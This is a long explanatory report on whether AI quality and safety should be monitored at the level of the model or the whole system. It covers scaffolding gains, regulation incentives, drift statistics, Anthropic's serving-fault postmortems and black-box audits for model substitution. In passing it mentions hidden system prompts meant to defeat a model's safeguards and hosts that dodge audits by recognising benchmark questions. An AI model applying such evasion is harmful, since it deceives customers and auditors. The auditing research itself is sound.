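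A model may become more capable after the tests, once somebody gives it better tools. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates by how much. Suppose a model trained with computing power C performs as well with a new tool as a model trained with computing power C′ does without it. The tool's "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with a calculator, a calendar and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain was more than 20. Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's experiments and had limited confidence in any single figure.

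They suggested that developers leave a "safety buffer" by activating protections before a model reaches the capability level they consider dangerous. If the buffer is wide enough, a test of the model could remain valid even after somebody builds a better scaffold. Google DeepMind uses such a buffer and may adjust its alert thresholds if progress makes the buffer too narrow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind only 25% for explaining how it allows for later enhancements, and asked for details of the enhancements and forecasts the company had used.

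In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), many of whom work at Google DeepMind, doubt that any developer can anticipate all the ways people will enhance its models. They report that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Some enhancements also depend on things a developer can't test with, such as a government's classified data. Goemans and colleagues still expect tests of models to remain important, and note that most systems built on frontier models don't meaningfully extend what the models can do. This suggests that a buffer would be adequate for most products.

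### The case for the system

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, that most safety questions make no sense until someone specifies how and where people will use the model. Their main example is phishing. An email that tricks an employee into opening a harmful link may look like any other work email. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which the model never sees, so the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences outside the model, such as in email scanners.

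They also want anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. An analyst who reviews hundreds of requests from one account has much more evidence than a model that judges each request separately. The analyst may also be able to connect the account to an attack that has already happened.

The essay gives weaker support for monitoring ordinary quality at the system level. Narayanan and Kapoor focus mainly on misuse and say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They accept that studying models makes sense when people rely too much on flawed legal or medical advice, and cite an investigation in which most models often answered questions about an election wrongly. The housing assistant's mistakes resemble these cases more than phishing. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, claims only that some safety measures work best in the model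 and others in the system or its setting.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, makes a broader case for looking beyond the model. It calls capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient" and proposes evaluating AI in three layers: what it can do, how people interact with it, and how it affects society. In the paper's misinformation example, a capability test can measure how often a model produces false statements. Whether anyone believes those statements depends on who is using the product and how clearly it labels AI-written text, so evaluators also have to study users. Damage to public knowledge depends on wider conditions, such as whether trusted fact-checkers exist.

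Safety engineers reached a similar view long before chatbots existed. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in systems controlled by software. Leveson argues that reliable components don't guarantee a safe system. Accidents happen when people and machines fail to keep the whole system within safe limits. As *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains, this can happen even if every component meets its specification. (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy.)

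Under Leveson's approach, whoever controls a process needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the state of the process, and an accurate understanding of how it works. Many accidents occur because that understanding no longer matches reality. In the housing case, the supplier might believe that caseworkers still check each answer after they have stopped.

Dobbe's example of this kind of failure is a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian while the test driver was looking at her phone. US investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also blamed Uber for overseeing its drivers badly and for having no adequate way to deal with their growing complacency. Leveson, drawing on the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, expects this kind of decline because systems tend to move towards higher risk, especially under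 pressure to cut costs. Managers can look for early signs of it. Dobbe recommends audits, incident investigations and reporting systems that staff can use without fear of blame.

In practice, a system has no obvious boundary. An investigator could go on from the assistant to the caseworkers, the city's budget and the housing market, and never finish. According to Dobbe, Leveson draws the boundary around the conditions that designers have some control over. For the housing supplier, those would include the index and the supplier's instructions to caseworkers, but not rents. Dobbe also warns that AI's flexibility makes these methods hard to apply.

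AI agents strengthen the case for watching the system. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents, describes an agent as a model M, a harness H (another word for scaffold) and an environment E, and treats safety as a property of the combination. The same model can pose different risks in a different harness because it can take different actions. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that when several agents decide together, the way they are connected determines safety, and their weights do not. They report that changing the order in which agents speak can change the result, and that early judgements spread through the group whether or not they are correct. Tests of one agent at a time would miss both effects. But these effects show only that connections matter, not that weights don't. If every agent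 has the same wrong income limit, rearranging the agents will not correct it.

Courts may also have to distinguish the system from the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese case about AlienChat, an app that produced obscene material. The court convicted the app's developers and did not blame the underlying model, because it found that other parts of the app had led the model to produce the material.

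### Rules for both levels, or for the company

Putting all the duties on the firms that build products could make those products less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) studied this with a simple game in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. A model's developer invests in safety, a product firm adds to that investment, and the two share revenue that rises with the safety of the finished product. Each firm's cost rises with the square of its contribution.

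Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, the firms split the revenue equally, and contributing x units costs a firm x². Without regulation, each firm contributes 1 unit, the product has a safety level of 2, and each firm earns 4 − 1 = 3. Now suppose a regulator requires the product firm to reach a level of 1.6. The developer can contribute nothing and leave the product firm to supply all 1.6 units, which raises the developer's profit to 3.2. The product firm's profit falls to 3.2 − 2.56 = 0.64, but that is still better than leaving the market. The regulation has reduced safety from 2 to 1.6. Requiring the developer to contribute at least 1 unit would bring it back to 2.

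In the full version of the game, which also includes performance, suitable standards for both firms can improve safety and leave both better off. Laufer has since written in Fast Company Middle East that the game does not measure the effect of any actual law. The game also assumes that both firms can observe safety, so it doesn't show how to measure it. But the incentive it describes is realistic, since a model's developer has less reason to look for faults itself if deployers must monitor everything.

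Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company that develops a model. Their sample law would cover any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. They argue that limits based on training compute became less useful in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1 and the much smaller o1-mini. These models improved by taking longer on each answer, and o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding although it almost certainly fell below the proposed limits. A company can also create risks that no test of its models would reveal, for example by failing to vet its staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se" and that a widely used AI system needs continuous monitoring.

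Several US states have since combined the two approaches. According to the Center for Data Innovation, California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by its training compute but applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, and New York adopted similar language in March 2026. ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, wants minimum federal standards for the safety frameworks that large developers publish.

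Regulating large companies would cover a developer's own products, such as ChatGPT, along with its models. It would do little for the housing assistant, because neither its supplier nor the city spends close to $1 billion on AI. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers asking model developers to monitor the firms that build on their models, and concludes that the developers are unlikely to manage every risky modification. Much of this monitoring would be impractical for models that anyone can download.

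### What monitoring can detect in principle

A standard benchmark keeps the harness H and the environment E fixed, so its score can't reflect a change in either. If the score falls by more than chance would explain, the cause is therefore probably the model or the servers running it. When the questions go through the live product instead, the cause is harder to identify because a fall could come from any part of the product. The questions are still fixed, so the test still can't detect a change in the applicants.

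Sampling live outputs without grading them can reveal only a change in how often each kind of answer occurs. If the assistant approved 30% of applicants both before and after an engineer rebuilt its index, but approved different people, the approval rate would not show the change. Concept drift could also leave the rate unchanged.

More data of this kind doesn't solve the problem. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) imagined an observer who knows everything about the old cases, including the correct answers, and everything about the new cases except the correct answers. They proved that, if the model could be any model, the observer can determine the model's accuracy on the new cases only when the available information and assumptions allow just one possible relation between inputs and correct answers, P(Y | X).

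A deliberately crude example illustrates the result. A housing assistant approves every applicant with irregular earnings and refuses everyone else. At first, 180 of every 1,000 applicants have irregular earnings, and later 500 do.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Irregular earnings (approved) | Regular earnings (refused) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 180, of whom 90 are eligible | 820, of whom 10 are eligible | 90% |
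| Later, if eligibility within each group stays the same | 500, of whom 250 are eligible | 500, of whom 6 are eligible | 74% |
| Later, if more eligible people apply but are otherwise like earlier ones | 500, of whom 450 are eligible | 500, of whom 50 are eligible | 90% |

Statisticians call the change in the second row covariate shift and the one in the third row label shift. The supplier sees the same applications and the same 500 approvals in both cases, so unless it knows which shift has happened, it can't tell whether the assistant is as accurate as before or much worse.

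Useful estimates are still possible when the assumptions hold. Garg and colleagues propose choosing a confidence level so that the share of old answers below it equals the known error rate. If 10% of the old answers were wrong and 16% of the new ones fall below that level, the estimated error rate is 16%. On various image and text datasets, this method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But it works only if the model becomes less confident as it makes more mistakes. An assistant that reads last year's income limits may remain just as confident while giving wrong answers.

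### How many answers someone has to grade

If reviewers know the correct answers, they can measure accuracy directly, but detecting a small change takes a lot of work. Suppose the supplier grades one random sample of answers from before a change and another from after it. A test at 5% significance gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. With 80% power, it detects a real change of the expected size 80% of the time. If the accuracy goes from p₁ to p₂, the number of answers needed in each sample is about

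n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

To tell 90% accuracy from 88%, this gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,800 answers per sample.

A fault that ruins 1% of requests is much harder to detect. If the assistant was already wrong 10% of the time, a tenth of the ruined answers would have been wrong anyway, so the error rate rises only from 10% to 10.9%. Detecting that rise would require about 18,100 answers in each sample, and grading both samples at five minutes per answer would take about 3,000 hours.

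Good logs can greatly reduce the number of answers the supplier has to grade. If the supplier knows which requests pass through the faulty component, it can grade only the answers to those requests. Their error rate has gone from 10% to 100%, so five answers from before the change and five from after would be enough to detect it. But someone has to suspect that component first, or routinely compare results for each component whenever its version changes.

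Repeated benchmarks also need fewer answers, because the supplier can compare each answer with the earlier answer to the same question. If an update makes 2% of the answers worse and none better, about 400 questions are enough to detect it. If it makes 6% worse and 4% better, the net loss is still two points, but the supplier needs about 2,000 questions. This is a strong argument for repeated benchmarks, as long as the fault affects the questions in them.

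*Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes monitoring as relatively easy once someone has chosen a measure, but warns that tracking many measures can overwhelm engineers with false alarms. With 20 independent measures, each tested at 5% significance, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if nothing has changed. A stricter threshold of 0.25% for each measure would reduce false alarms, but the supplier would then need about 7,300 answers per sample, instead of 3,800, to detect the fall from 90% to 88%. The paper also points out that every method for detecting anomalies requires someone to specify what counts as one, so a team can still miss a harm it never thought of.

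### Evidence that would favour each side

Real failures can help decide between the two approaches. The evidence would favor watching the model if fixed tests revealed faults before users complained, or if the same fault appeared in unrelated products that shared only the model's weights. The case would also be stronger if tests with a safety buffer correctly anticipated what people later achieved with better scaffolds.

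The case for watching the system would be stronger if the model's test scores stayed level while people's results got worse, or if the same weights were safe with one set of tools and caused harm with another. It would also be stronger if the first warning of a problem came from a configuration log, a complaint or a record of outcomes, and if engineers fixed the problem without changing the weights.

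A fault in one part of an AI system can sometimes be detected by monitoring another part. Faulty serving software, for example, is a system-level problem, but it may lower a model's score on a benchmark that runs through the same servers. Such a case would support model-centric monitoring as a way to detect the fault, even though retraining the model would not fix it.

Published incidents probably make monitoring look less effective than it is. A company that catches a bad update overnight has little reason to announce it, while a failure that reaches thousands of users is hard to hide.

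## Faults in the software that served Claude in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has twice published detailed accounts of its Claude assistants getting worse while the models' weights stayed the same. Both times users noticed the decline, and the company's own tests didn't confirm it at first.

In April 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic said he saw nowhere that "drift could happen". He said every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software at the same temperature (quoted in Willison 2024). Anthropic's customer guide *Model IDs and versioning* now states that each model ID has fixed weights, but that the router, the safety classifiers and the software that picks tokens can all change. If a stable model starts to behave differently, Anthropic considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause.

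### Three faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic serves Claude through its own API (the interface that other software uses to send requests), Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The models run on Amazon Trainium, NVIDIA GPU and Google TPU chips. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three overlapping faults.

On 5 August, the router began sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. These servers were set up for a feature Anthropic had not yet released, a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread requests across machines sent many more short requests to those servers. The share of misrouted requests reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below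 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

The fault affected users unevenly, which these averages don't show. Routing was "sticky", so if one message went to the wrong server, the follow-up messages probably did too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished applying it to its own platforms and Vertex AI by 16 September. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic unveils three infrastructure bugs behind Claude's performance issues* dates the Bedrock fix to 18 September.

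**Corrupted output.** On 25 August, Anthropic put a faulty configuration on the TPU servers behind its own API. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic does not say what share of requests was affected. An earlier notice, quoted by Willison, reported 56.5 hours of lower quality in Opus 4.1 after an update to the serving software, and the dates match this fault. Anthropic had stopped the problem in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 by 28 August, but Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted text until 2 September.

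**Wrong choice of token.** This fault also arose on TPUs and had a longer history. A model gives every candidate token a probability, and the serving software draws one at random from the most likely candidates. To find them, it has to sort probabilities spread over tens of chips. The model calculated the probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into chip instructions, converted some steps to 32-bit numbers for speed. Two steps could therefore identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes left off the list. If "Paris" has a probability of 97% and is left off, the software has to choose among the tokens that share the other 3%.

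Anthropic's engineers had noticed the disappearing token in December 2024, when the temperature was zero, and had added a workaround. On 25 or 26 August 2025 (Anthropic gives both dates), they corrected the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, believing it was no longer necessary. The workaround had been hiding a second error in approximate top-k, a shortcut that quickly finds the most likely tokens. The shortcut returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome.

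Anthropic confirmed this error in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports consistent with the error. It never reproduced the error in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution.

### Why the evaluations missed the decline

Before releasing a change, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and tried the change on a small group of servers or users. None of this showed the decline users were describing. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A stray token in the middle of a long solution may leave the final answer correct, in which case a benchmark that scores only final answers will not detect the error.

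Anthropic also admitted relying too heavily on "noisy" evaluations, whose scores vary even when nothing is wrong. The small share of affected requests made the faults even harder to detect. Even if every misrouted request in early August had failed, overall accuracy would have fallen by less than one percentage point, and detecting a drop that small takes many thousands of graded answers.

The complaints were hard to interpret too. The earliest, in early August, looked like the usual variation in user feedback. Later reports seemed to contradict each other, because people on different platforms described different symptoms and others saw nothing wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's routing change, because it had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes. Cesarano and Monperrus propose recording software versions with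 every response to solve this problem, though the records would have to include the router's settings.

Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't simply look up the failed requests and run them again. The rules are worth having despite the delay, and they make voluntary reports more valuable. Software can help a little, for example by searching for Thai characters in answers to English questions without anyone reading the conversations.

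Anthropic was still revising its public account of the faults after announcing fixes. On 9 September, it said in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status updates, that it had resolved two separate faults, and it thanked users for detailed reports that had helped isolate them. Three days later, it added Opus 3 to the list of affected models.

A firm that had built its own product on Claude would have had even less information. If it had logged the model's ID with every answer, the ID would have been the same throughout August. The kind of monitoring that the NIST framework and Article 72 call for might have shown the firm that answers were getting worse, but the firm would have needed Anthropic's records to trace the problem to the router.

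### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in the product. The changes also affected the related products Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the API, so a benchmark sent straight to the API would have missed them.

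Claude Code has an "effort" setting that controls how long the model reasons before it acts. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because at high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Users could switch back, and Anthropic added several notices to tell them so, but most kept the default. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April.

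Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to why it made each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic released an update meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again on every later turn. As the model lost more of this record, users saw it repeat itself and make odd tool choices. The deletions also prevented the software from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than they expected.

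Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by the company's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions.

The remaining change was a line that Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April, telling the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in a final answer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. In one of these tests, the new line lowered scores by 3%. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

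The tests found the same 3% drop in the older Opus 4.6, whose weights had not changed, which is good evidence that the instruction caused it. A user who noticed worse code on 16 April could reasonably have blamed Opus 4.7, a new model released on the same day as the instruction.

Some users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and was rationing it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but denied ever deliberately degrading its models. The suspicion was understandable, because all three changes were meant to save time or tokens. It can't be confirmed or ruled out from the published evidence, because the only full account comes from the company.

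### What revealed each fault

| Fault | Dates | Duration | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 30 days | An investigation prompted by complaints |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | 8 days | The same investigation |
| Wrong choice of token | 25 or 26 August to 12 September 2025 | 17 or 18 days | The same investigation for Haiku 3.5, later user reports for Opus 3 |
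| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | 34 days | Internal tests before release, then complaints |
| Lost reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | 15 days | Complaints |
| Limit on words | 16 to 20 April 2026 | 4 days | A wider set of tests, during an investigation prompted by complaints |

The limit on words, which an output test identified, was the shortest-lived fault. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Anthropic was already looking for problems when it introduced the limit. The lower effort setting lasted longest, although it was not hidden. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort, and the company had judged the gain in speed to be worth it.

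### Whether better output tests would have been enough

Anthropic mostly needed better tests of Claude's outputs to catch the corrupted text and the limit on words. A program can recognise Thai characters in an English answer without knowing the correct answer, and a wider set of tests did expose the limit on words. The tests for the effort setting had already worked, but Anthropic misjudged what its users wanted.

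The case is weaker for the other faults. Tests sent through the live router would probably have exposed the misrouting at 16% of requests, but not easily at 0.8%. A log check comparing the length of each request with the type of server that handled it could have found the problem on the first day, without grading any answers. The lost reasoning is even harder for a benchmark to detect, because it appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and few benchmarks wait that long. Counting the blocks of reasoning that Claude Code sent with each request would have been simpler. Anthropic's engineers isolated the faulty shortcut with a small test program that gave correct results on ordinary processors. Running the same calculation on two kinds of chip tests the infrastructure directly, without asking the model any questions.

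Studies of other serving software also suggest that output tests catch some faults of this kind and miss others. *Ekka* (2026) examines 70 reported problems in which the software kept running but produced bad results. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was plausible text with lower benchmark scores. The sample includes only reported problems, so benchmarks may catch fewer of the rest. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a survey of 929 bugs in five inference engines, where over 35% of the bugs caused no crash, and another analysis in which most bugs had escaped the existing tests. Faults can also arise after the model produces its output. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes one in which the software mislabelled pieces of a correct answer on their way to the user's program, so that separate tool calls merged into one unreadable instruction. A benchmark of the model alone would not detect this,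 but a test of the whole product might.

Most of the checks that Anthropic announced after the two episodes still depend on outputs.

| Check | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Evaluations that better separate working from broken software (2025) | Outputs |
| Continuous evaluations on the live service (2025) | Outputs, after they have passed through the real router and chips |
| Tests for unexpected characters before release (2025) | Outputs |
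| A broad set of tests for each model after every edit to the system prompt (2026) | Outputs, at the moment the instructions change |
| Tools for reviewing and auditing edits to the prompt (2026) | The instructions |
| Automated code review that can read more of the related code (2026) | The software around the model |
| More staff using the same version as the public (2026) | The product in everyday use |

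The first four focus on the model, though running evaluations on the live service is an improvement because a router fault can now affect the score.

The code review inspects the software directly, and Anthropic tried it on the changes that had introduced the lost-reasoning bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could read all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. This was easier than catching the bug in advance, because the engineers already knew which changes to examine. Anthropic also promised gradual releases and longer trial periods for any change that might reduce quality. These measures limit how many people a fault reaches, but someone still has to notice the fault.

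Three months later, two members of the Claude Code team described the new controls in an interview, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). A designated employee now has to approve any change to the system prompt. The team also turns complaints about habits, such as stopping partway through a job to ask whether to continue, into tests, one at a time and in order of priority. Cat Wu, one of the two, said that this was "not 100% coverage" and that the team was not completely confident that an edit to the prompt would improve the product. A test written from a complaint can stop an old problem from returning, but users will probably encounter the next unfamiliar problem before there is a test for it.

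## Outside tests that detect a change behind a model's interface

A firm that builds on somebody else's model can only send requests and read the answers. It can't inspect the router, the inference engine or any system prompt the host adds. Researchers have been studying how much such an outsider can learn, and their results are the best evidence that outputs alone can reveal a system-level change.

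### Comparing two sets of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a statistical comparison. An auditor has a trusted copy of a model, the reference, and wants to know whether a company's endpoint (the address at which it serves the model) gives each possible answer with the same probability as the reference. Comparing single answers would not work, because the wording varies from one request to the next.

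The auditor first chooses some prompts. The main experiments used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, which the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens. The auditor then collects about ten answers per prompt from the reference and ten from the endpoint, and compares answers to the same prompt in pairs, counting the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the two sets is

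average matches within the reference + average matches within the endpoint − 2 × average matches between them

Suppose that, on average, two reference answers match at 20 of 50 positions, two endpoint answers also match at 20, but a reference answer and an endpoint answer match at only 17. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance close to zero.

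Even two samples from the same model will differ somewhat by chance, so the auditor needs a threshold. The auditor can set one by repeatedly drawing two samples from the reference, measuring the distance between them, and finding the value that only 5% of these distances exceed. An endpoint fails if its distance from the reference is above this threshold.

In simulations, the test's median power was 77.4% against quantised models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It could also detect further training on programming examples, although every test prompt came from Wikipedia. An auditor therefore doesn't always need to guess which task a change has affected.

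In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints where nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. They used a stricter 1% threshold and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from Meta's weights at both 16-bit and 32-bit precision. Eleven failed, including all of Perplexity's. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than $1. These results are too old to guide a customer's choice of host today, because the companies have had more than two years to change their models and software.

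Together.ai was one of only two companies that had disclosed changes affecting their outputs. It had disclosed quantisation, yet all its endpoints passed, so a pass may not mean that a company serves the original weights. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together, but the researchers state that no company saw the results before publication.

### Checks cheap enough to run every hour

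A single audit can cost under $1, but the cost of frequent checks adds up. The DailyBench project ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a lower-cost method that uses the probabilities a model assigns to candidate tokens. Some companies return the logarithms of the highest probabilities on request, and these carry far more information than the chosen token alone. The method sends the letter "x", asks for one token, and repeats this to average out small fluctuations between identical requests. A permutation test then compares the averages from two periods by shuffling the measurements between the periods many times and checking whether the real difference is unusually large compared with the shuffled ones.

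The team tried three methods on 290 altered versions of five small models. Some alterations were as small as a single step of further training. The score below is the probability that a method rates an altered model as more different than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
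| 100 algebra questions from a benchmark | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Chauvin and colleagues then tracked 189 real endpoints from ten companies for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models, where customers might expect the most stability. The team asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. None of the companies confirmed a change, so the number of false alarms among the 37 is unknown.

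Log-probabilities are often unavailable. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, describes a test that needs only the text. At a temperature of zero, the software picks the most likely token, so most prompts produce the same first token every time. For a few prompts, two tokens are so nearly tied that rounding errors decide between them, and the first token varies across repeated requests. Even a slight change to the model or its software can break the tie, and an auditor can detect this because one of the two tokens stops appearing.

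To find such prompts, the auditor sends many short random prompts three times each and keeps those that get different answers. Each later check sends five of the kept prompts three times each. This method costs $2.20 a year for hourly checks and scored 0.9 on a similar set of altered models. A version of Model Equality Testing run at zero temperature cost $67 a year and scored 0.88.

In a daily trial on 53 endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. A customer who hadn't read the changelog could have learned of the switch from 15 short requests a day. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, about a fifth had no usable prompts. Two of these hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers could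 not see the first token it wrote.

### Finding a partial substitution

The two cheap methods compare an endpoint with its own past, so they can't show whether it served the advertised model to begin with. Checking that requires a reference for the advertised model, and it is harder if a host sends only some requests to a cheaper model.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested existing methods against hosts that try to avoid detection. Classifiers trained to recognise a model from its text were right about half the time when choosing between an original model and its 8-bit version, no better than guessing. Benchmarks did little better. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its quantised version scored 77.8%, while on science questions the quantised version scored higher. Model Equality Testing did no better than chance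 when only 20% of the answers came from the quantised model. A host could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

Ordinary questions are harder for a host to recognise. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send an endpoint 100 questions from real conversations, once each, and generate 100 answers to each question with a local copy of the model. They score every answer by how unlikely its tokens are under the local copy, then rank the endpoint's answer to each question among the local ones. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any rank, so the ranks should be spread evenly over the 100 questions.

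This test can detect a change to the system that leaves the model's weights the same. When the researchers added a hidden system prompt meant to defeat the model's safeguards, the test detected the change about 86% to 90% of the time, averaged over every share of affected requests from none to all. Those prompts were drastic, and a small edit to the assistant's tone might be harder to detect. The test detected 8-bit versions of two of the three models tested only about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate.

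An honest host's answers may also differ from the auditor's reference, because the host has chosen its own temperature, system prompt or penalty for repeated words. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by generating reference answers under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. The test measures how unlikely each answer from the endpoint is under a local copy of the model, then adjusts one temperature setting until the batch as a whole looks typical. This removes most of the effect of a setting that shifts every answer, but an occasional answer from another model still stands out. The test raises an alarm if the number of such outliers in 200 answers exceeds a threshold of five to eight, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

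The team, from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tried this on 26 endpoints that it classed as honest from their documentation and a short probe. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. The team also simulated hosts that sent 10% of requests to a different model, in 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and answer length. In 13 of these, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 cents. With the same allowance for honest variation, the two older tests detected none of the 10% substitutions in the team's comparison, though the team was comparing them with its own test.

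The test's results depend heavily on its list of legitimate configurations. When the list left out repetition penalties, the test wrongly flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits. With the full list, it flagged a host that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. The added prompt does change the system, but a customer who had read the host's documentation might not call it a fault.

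For a closed model, testers can use the official service as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Model Equality Testing to compare three "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models, with the official services. It found that one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from OpenAI's. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) audited ten commercial gateways and found substituted models, poorer memory of earlier messages and inaccurate bills.

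### What a difference means

A test can correctly detect a change that makes answers better, worse or just longer. The best-known example is a 2023 study that many people took as proof that ChatGPT was deteriorating. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-4. OpenAI had labelled these as separate versions, so this was an announced change of model. The revised paper gives these results:

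| Task for GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that passed its tests exactly as written | 52% | 10% |
| Code that passed after removal of surrounding text | 52% | 70% |
| Multi-step questions, answered through an agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The June version had begun to wrap its code in the formatting marks that chat windows use. A program that ran the answer directly would fail, even though the code itself had improved. The agent's gain also came partly from formatting, because its software could not read some of the March version's correct answers.

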